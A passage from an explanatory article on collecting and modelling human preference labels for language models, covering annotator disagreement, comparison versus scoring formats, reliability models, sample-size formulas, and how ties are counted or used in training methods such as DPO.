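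Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings in nearly the opposite way, as a record of real differences in values. For example, annotators with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings. But personal characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of them. The remaining variation could reflect differing readings, unstable opinions and tastes that the questionnaire didn't cover.

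### From harm ratings to pairwise choices

A harm classification can reverse while the preference between two answers stays the same. Suppose Maya rates the harm of two answers at 40 and 60, and Ravi rates them at 20 and 40. With a cut-off at 50, only Maya classifies the second answer as harmful. If they had to choose the safer answer, both would pick the first. Differences in how people use a scale can change a classification, but they disappear when each person compares two answers. The 18.6% and 11.3% therefore don't estimate how many pairwise labels would change.

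Other parts of the argument apply better to pairwise choices. In a separate test on PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts they considered equivalent and found gaps of more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. If wording can change a rating that much, the wording of an answer or a criterion might well change which answer someone chooses. But the first reactor prompt also scored 15 points higher on average, so many annotators may have seen a real difference in meaning that the researchers didn't.

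Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They object mainly to value-laden or ambiguous comparisons, and to trivial ones such as choosing between two greetings. Repeated judgements of the same pair, like those in the chatbot memory study, test their objection more directly than harm ratings do.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

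The answer format may also create disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the common belief that people judge more reliably when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs in both formats at different times. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they chose A, B or neither and said how much better their choice was. The instructions left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

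Two students judged each pair. To compare the formats, the researchers turned each student's two scores into a preference for the higher-scoring answer, or a tie if the scores were equal.

| Agreement between two students | Comparing | Scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 59% | 54% |
| Lenient agreement | 81% | 86% |
| Opposite choices | 19% | 14% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

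Direct comparison's five-point lead in strict agreement is about as large as chance could produce with 720 pairs, and scoring leads by the same amount on lenient agreement. Much of the difference comes from ties. When students scored each answer separately, one had a tie and the other a preference in 32% of pairs, compared with 22% when they compared the answers directly.

A student's direct choice between two answers matched the preference implied by the same student's scores in only 60% of cases, and went the opposite way in 12%. Two different students who compared the answers agreed almost as often, in 59% of cases. If stable differences in taste caused most of the disagreement, students should have matched themselves much more often than they matched each other. Kappa does show a somewhat larger gap, at 0.50 within students and 0.40 between them.

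Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' ratings were at least three steps apart on the five-step scale. In the comparison format, that means one student found an answer much better than the alternative, which the other student preferred. About 13% of comparisons and 10% of separate scores were ambiguous, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11.

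The researchers conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the item. Their experiment can't fully support this, because no student judged the same pair twice in the same format. With only two people per item, a slip by either one can make an item ambiguous in one session and not in the next. This ordinary inconsistency might have produced much of the low overlap even if the format had no effect. A third session that repeated the comparisons would settle the question.

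### Translations and legal documents

Professional translators agreed slightly more when they saw two translations side by side. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three people judge each translation in three formats. The table shows how much they agreed on which of two translations was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

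| Format | Chinese to English | English to German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time, marking errors | 0.22 | 0.23 | Baseline |
| Side by side, marking errors | 0.25 | 0.36 | About 20% more |
| Side by side, choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 | About 60% less |

Choosing the better translation improved agreement by 0.02 at most. The one sizeable gain was for German, when translators compared two translations side by side and marked the errors in them. The side-by-side layout probably helped them notice when both translations had the same error. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% if they saw them together.

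The translators made the separate judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so practice may explain part of the gain. Song and colleagues also chose pairs of systems of similar quality, which helps explain why agreement was low in every format.

In a study of legal documents, lawyers recovered the intended quality ranking better by comparing documents than by scoring them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write documents for 30 legal tasks, with hidden instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a detailed checklist or compared them in pairs. Across 51 lawyers, the document meant to be better won 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons based on checklist scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison and 4.7 minutes for a checklist.

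These results concern accuracy more than consistency. Each lawyer usually saw different versions of the documents, so two lawyers almost never compared the same pair of texts. When two lawyers compared the same two quality levels, they made the same choice 55.3% of the time. This is close to the 55.7% expected if each independently picked the better level 66.9% of the time, so their agreement apparently came almost entirely from a mild shared tendency to prefer the better documents.

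Much of that preference was associated with length, since the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons after the model had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so length bias may not explain the whole fall. Still, a side-by-side layout makes differences in length obvious, and annotators who all favour the longer document will agree for a reason unrelated to the quality of the legal work.

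### When comparison gives steadier labels

Comparison helps most when different people would otherwise score the two answers. Suppose Maya would give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while Ravi, who is stricter, would give them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer A by one point. But if Ravi scores only A and Maya scores only B, both answers get a 3 and the preference disappears. In the studies of students and translators, the same people judged both texts, so differences in strictness cancelled out. This may be why comparison had so little advantage there.

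Comparison should also be more consistent when two answers share most of their content, as two translations of one sentence do, because the differences are easier to see. It is less likely to help in the jumper example, where the answers have little in common and annotators still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against completeness.

For most projects, speed is the more dependable benefit of asking only which text is better. Translators can judge about two and a half times as many translations in the same time this way, even if their labels are no more consistent.

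### A remedy for each cause

When annotators disagree because they interpret the task differently, the instructions need to be clearer. In the jumper example, a project could add the age of the stain to the question and say whether the advice has to be safe to follow. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators to find out how they interpret the task. The project can then test the new wording by having a few dozen disputed pairs relabelled. If people still disagree in the same way, the original wording was probably not the cause.

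Adding annotators helps correct errors made in haste, because a majority can outvote them, but it doesn't correct errors that most annotators share. For example, if most annotators don't know enough about wool to judge an answer about it, the project needs someone who does, or a note beside the question with the relevant facts.

Where people differ in taste, the project should keep the spread of labels. A majority vote would record only Tom's side or only Maya's, and a reward model trained on it can't distinguish contested choices from obvious ones. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models were slightly worse than chance at identifying pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Given one strongly disputed MultiPref pair and one other pair, such a model ranked the disputed pair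 as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard model trained on majority votes. It predicted which answer people preferred just as well as the standard model. The improvement is modest, and a wide range doesn't show why people disagreed, because four people like Omar can produce the same two-two split as two like Maya and two like Tom.

Giving annotators some pairs twice helps to tell those cases apart before keeping the spread of judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. That many repeats can reveal only extreme cases, since an annotator who makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from 48% to 85%.

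If most annotators change their minds about a pair when they see it again, the developer can remove it from the training data or count it as a tie when ranking models. Disagreement between annotators is a poor reason on its own to discard a pair. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the ambiguous comparisons, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64, but that was inevitable because these were the pairs with the largest disagreements. The same filter would delete every pair on which Maya and Tom strongly and consistently disagree.

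## How many judgements to collect and how to combine them

A project that can afford 3,000 labels could collect judgements from five annotators on each of 600 pairs, or a single judgement on each of 3,000 pairs. The first plan makes each pair's label more reliable, which matters most when the labels are used to check an LLM judge's accuracy. The second compares two models more precisely because it covers more questions. It usually also suits reward model training, since random errors partly cancel out across many pairs.

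### Majority votes

If each annotator is right on 70% of pairs, two annotators are both right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. A majority vote of three annotators is right when at least two of them are right, which happens on 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of pairs. A majority vote of five is right on 84%.

These figures assume that every pair has a right answer, that annotators make errors independently and that all pairs are equally hard. The last column of the table drops the last assumption. There, every annotator is right on half of the pairs, but the other half need specialist knowledge, and each annotator has only a 40% chance of getting each of those right. The average annotator is still right 70% of the time.

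| Annotators per pair | Majority right if all pairs are equally hard | Majority right if half the pairs need specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% |

When the set includes specialist pairs, adding annotators makes the labels slightly worse, because the majority is usually wrong on those pairs. The jumper comparison is a specialist pair if most annotators know as little about wool as Lena. Higher agreement doesn't mean the labels are more accurate here. Two annotators would agree on 76% of the mixed pairs, compared with 58% of the equally hard ones, even though the majority is less accurate on the mixed pairs.

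When annotators differ in taste, the vote shows only which preference was more common among the people asked, because there is no right answer.

A project can save money by asking for a third label only when the first two differ. The result is always the same as a majority of three, but if annotators are 70% accurate, it takes an average of 2.4 labels per pair. For a majority of five, stopping as soon as three annotators agree reduces the average to 3.9 labels. If annotators can also answer "neither", three of them can give three different labels, so the project needs to decide how to handle pairs without a majority before it sees the results.

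### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, while a reliability model gives more weight to annotators who seem to be right more often. The model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when the right label is A, a tie or B. Suppose Maya and Ravi have the following matrices.

| Right label | Maya: A | Maya: neither | Maya: B | Ravi: A | Ravi: neither | Ravi: B |
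|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Tie | 20% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 80% | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Suppose also that A is right for 40% of pairs, B for 40% and a tie for 20%. On one pair, Maya chooses A and Ravi chooses neither, so a vote would have no winner. The model multiplies how common each right label is by the chance that it would lead to these two choices:

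- A: 0.4 × 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.144
- Tie: 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.036
- B: 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.009

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives probabilities of 76% for A, 19% for a tie and 5% for B. Ravi's label lowers A's probability only slightly because Ravi often chooses "neither" when one answer is better.

In practice, nobody knows the right labels in advance. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a solution in 1979. The analyst starts with a guess at the right labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's matrix. The analyst then uses the matrices to improve the guess, re-estimates the matrices from the improved guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

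Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement. It labelled 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each dataset under a method that weights all annotators equally. The researchers removed these ties before training and gave less weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed.

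They then trained two language models with three methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference labels to train a language model without a separate reward model. On automated benchmarks, 32 of 36 results were better than those from the same training with annotators weighted equally. With DPO, for example, Llama 3 8B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about instead raised it to only 45.2%, so the gain probably doesn't come only from discarding uncertain labels.

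Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs on which equal weighting had forced a decision. But the method doesn't require the answers in its "tie" class to be of equal quality. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the model can also learn to class that pair as a tie. The filter may therefore remove the same strongly disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep.

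The reliability scores need similar care. In MultiPref, they averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs, so they reflect a lack of data more than poor work. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator, which may combine the work of many people.

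More fundamentally, the method estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone. If most annotators prefer the hot-water answer, it will rate Maya, who knows about wool, as unreliable on such pairs. Including some pairs whose answers an expert has checked would give the method outside evidence.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

When the aim is to compare two models, labelling new pairs gives a more precise estimate than relabelling old ones. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer model X's answer on half of the questions and 40% prefer it on the other half, so its overall win rate is 60%. With one label on each of 600 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points. With the same 600 labels spread over 120 questions, five on each, it is about 5.1 points, because the result depends more on which questions are in the sample.

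Taking a majority vote on each question before averaging also changes the result. With five annotators per question, X would win the vote on 94% of questions of the first type and 32% of the second. Its win rate would rise from 60%, which is how often one person prefers its answer, to 63%, which is how often it wins a panel's vote.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the preference margin, *d*. A test at the 5% level detects a lead when the winner's observed share of decisive labels is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For a share near one half, the standard error is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of decisive labels. For 90% of repeated studies to detect the lead, which statisticians call 90% power, the true margin must be 1.28 standard errors larger still. So d = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, which gives

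n = 2.63/d²

| Winner's share of decisive labels | Preference margin | Decisive labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. The top two models in the Arena table in November 2026 were seven points apart, which corresponds to the leader winning about 51% of votes, so comparing them directly would need roughly 26,000 decisive votes.

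Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, used this formula to estimate how often such small margins occur. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Chatbot Arena votes each, the median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 labels to detect. But six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 500 labels to detect. With only 34 pairs, the true share with margins this small could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%.

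Ties were more common when the two models were closely matched. The median tie rate was 21.1% for pairs with margins of 0.10 or less, compared with 11.4% for all 34 pairs. A fixed indifference threshold would produce much of this difference. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a threshold that gives 21% ties between equal models gives about 14% at the median margin.

A project is also most likely to find no significant difference when it compares closely matched models. Lee stresses that such a result does not show that the two models are equal, because the project may have collected too few labels.

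### Planning the number of labels

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive labels to estimate the margin. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 labels, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the formula gives a required sample of 731 labels. But the 95% interval for that share runs from 42% to 69%. The true margin could be 0.19, which needs only about 75 labels, or the other model could be ahead. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that would affect the decision and collect enough labels to detect it. For example, if a developer would switch models only for a win rate of 55% or more, the project needs about 1,050 decisive labels regardless of the pilot result.

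The formula also assumes independent labels. If ten annotators give 100 labels each, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.02, the 1,000 labels carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.02) = 336 independent ones. Lee found almost no loss of this kind in the Arena votes, but tested only for correlation between votes on the same question. More than 99.9% of the questions had only one vote for a given pair of models, so there were almost no repeated votes to compare. The test also could not detect correlation between votes from the same visitor.

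Another suggestion is switching to a fixed set of well-chosen questions, such as MT-Bench, when the budget is too small for open-ended ones. Lee argues that this produces larger margins because the winner varies less from question to question. The published margins don't support that. The median margin was 0.29 on MT-Bench and 0.32 on Arena, and 20% of MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, a slightly larger share than on Arena. But the two sets include different pairs of models, so these figures don't show that fixed questions reduce margins either.

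Concentrating labels on the questions that best separate the models doesn't help much. Lee proves that this can't do substantially better than spreading labels in proportion to how common each type of question is, unless a few types account for most of the difference. In tests on existing labels, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench but didn't help on Arena votes. Concentrating labels also changes what the project measures, since a lead on selected questions may not hold on the full range.

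### The effect of a neither option on the number of labels

Offering a "neither" option reduces the number of decisive labels, but it can also widen the winner's lead among them. The table gives the formula's results under the Rao-Kupper model from the discussion of answer options, with a difference in strength of 0.5.

| Threshold | Stronger answer's share of decisive labels | Decisive labels needed | All labels needed |
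|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (t = 1) | 62% | 175 | 175 |
| t = 2 | 66% | 103 | 150 |
| t = 4 | 69% | 74 | 174 |

A moderate threshold saves about 25 labels because it removes a larger share of the noise than of the information about which answer is better. A threshold of t = 4 discards so many decisive labels that nearly all of the saving disappears.

Davidson's formula assumes that adding a tie option leaves the stronger answer's share of decisive labels at 62%. The project therefore still needs 175 decisive labels, and with the tie parameter v set to 1, it has to collect about 260 labels in all to get them. A project can't tell from the formulas alone whether a tie option will save or waste labels. It would have to test the same pairs with and without that option.

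### Dropping, splitting or modelling ties

Analysts can drop "neither" labels, count each as half a vote for each side, or use a model with a separate probability for ties. The table shows the difference in strength that each method would estimate from a very large sample when the true difference is 0.5.

| How annotators behave | Drop ties | Half a vote each | Fit Rao-Kupper | Fit Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
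| Rao-Kupper, t = 2 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Davidson, v = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the difference between two models if annotators call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold, but it gives the right answer if their ties follow Davidson's formula. Counting a tie as half a vote for each model understates the difference in both cases, as it did in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulation. Modelling ties explicitly removes the bias only if the statistical model is correct. For a single pair of models, fitting Davidson's formula gives the same estimate of the difference as dropping ties.

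The way ties are counted can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model X has 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties against a common opponent, and model Y has 58 wins, 36 losses and 6 ties. If ties are excluded, X leads by 64% to 62%. If each tie counts as half a win, Y leads by 61% to 60%. Publishing all three counts lets readers see that X loses less often and Y wins more often.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* describes counting a tie as half a vote for each answer as a common shortcut, and prefers models that give ties an explicit probability.

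*Prompt Perturbation* (2026) also warns that Davidson's formula, like Bradley-Terry, forces all models into a single order. If people tend to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, modelling ties won't fix the ranking.

The choice of method may matter less for large rankings than these examples suggest. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 language models, of which 20.4% were ties. Across the 12 versions whose rankings they compared, the top language models kept stable positions, while lower-ranked ones moved more. Versions that handled ties more flexibly predicted votes much better, but allowing for correlations between language models' performances affected the ranking more.

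Counting ties as half votes also requires its own sample-size calculation. Lee found that half votes reduced the margin at the 10th percentile from 0.133 to 0.105, and concluded that a project would need many more labels. But half votes vary less than wins and losses, and the formula for decisive labels ignores this. Suppose 20% of labels are ties and the margin among the rest is 0.10. Dropping the ties requires 263 decisive labels, or about 329 labels in total. Counting them as half votes shrinks the margin to 0.08, for which the formula gives 411 labels, but using the correct variance gives about 329 again.

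### Training without the neither labels

Developers who train models on preferences usually discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers kept pairs in which annotators had called one answer better or significantly better and discarded pairs of similar answers.

Discarding ties avoids teaching the model an arbitrary preference, but the model then never learns that two answers can be equally good. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with DPO only on clear preferences usually gave a probability close to 100% that one of two nearly equal translations was better.

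Forcing annotators to choose keeps the pairs but may introduce a different bias. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that if people with no preference pick at random, a Bradley-Terry reward model will underestimate differences in strength. With t = 2, a true difference of 0.5 is estimated as 0.45, the same as with half votes. The bias is at most ln((1 + t²)/(2t)), which is 0.22 for t = 2 and 0.75 for t = 4.

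This result depends on annotators picking at random when they are unsure. In the dot-counting experiment described earlier, people who felt unsure still seemed to lean towards the right answer. If annotators follow such leanings when they have to choose, forced choice has less bias or none, and correcting for bias would exaggerate the differences.

### Training on ties

DPO gives each answer a score based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. Training on an ordinary preference raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The tie-aware methods replace the Bradley-Terry formula with one that gives ties their own probability, so training on a tied pair brings the two scores closer together.

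For example, under the Rao-Kupper formula with t = 3, the penalty on a tied pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 1.40 when they differ by two points and 3.08 when they differ by four. If the scores are already equal, the pair has no effect on them.

Chen and colleagues tested both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson formula on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automated measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. For summarisation, they used a model trained with ordinary DPO to pick out the closest pairs.

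Adding these ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With the tie-aware formulas, performance was about as good as with ties left out, and the trained models stayed closer to the original. The main benefit was that these models recognised ties better. With one setting, ordinary DPO without ties correctly classified 87% of clear preferences but only 33% of ties in new translation pairs, while the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 75% of clear preferences and 72% of ties.

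Guo and colleagues report larger gains for TODO, which also uses the Rao-Kupper formula. They took 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with quality scores from GPT-4, and counted two answers as tied if their scores were equal. The table shows the average accuracy of the trained models on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Ties in the training data | Ordinary DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|---|
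| Mistral 7B | None | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

TODO's largest improvement came from training data without any ties, so ties can't explain it. TODO changes the training even on pairs that aren't ties, because it requires the preferred answer to lead by more than a threshold. Raising the share of ties from none to 20% improved TODO's average by less than 0.2 points for Mistral and slightly lowered it for Llama.

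Liu and colleagues had two language models identify ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 human preferences. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, so constructed ties depend heavily on the model that labels them. Tie-aware DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data increased, and it won well over half of comparisons when the data contained only ties. Language models also judged those comparisons. The researchers name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

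These studies also assume a value for the threshold. Under the Rao-Kupper formula, Guo and colleagues' setting implies that people call two equally good answers a tie about 24% of the time, while Chen and colleagues assume 50%. A developer with human labels could estimate the threshold from them instead.

### Tests with human ties

Guo and colleagues also ran a small test on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained Mistral 7B on data with either no ties or 17% ties and measured how well it predicted people's choices.

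| Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Ties helped TODO and hurt ordinary DPO, as should happen if TODO is a tie-aware method. But TODO's lead over the best result without ties is only one point, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points if the test contained 1,500 pairs, as the paper's UltraFeedback test did.

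More recent work with human labels concerns video. *SoliReward* (2025) trains a reward model to give two videos similar scores when annotators considered both good. This is meant to remove isolated high scores that a video generator could learn to exploit. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains on people's choices of A, B or a tie, and reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos quite different scores. For written answers, the Arena test by Guo and colleagues still seems to be the only one that compares tie-aware training with ordinary DPO on human ties.

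The advantage of constructed ties is that researchers can control what differs between the answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, take a preferred answer and change a feature that shouldn't affect its quality, such as its length. Training on the original and the altered copy as a tie teaches the model to ignore that feature. They select the ties to which the current model gives the most unequal scores, since equal scores need no correction. This reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as choosing ties at random did, but with fewer ties.

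A human "neither" label gives no such control. If Lena chooses "neither" because she can't tell which jumper answer is right, tie-aware training will bring the scores of the cool-water and hot-water answers closer together. The model would learn from her uncertainty that the water temperature doesn't matter. Developers who want to train on human ties should therefore use only pairs that annotators marked as equally good.
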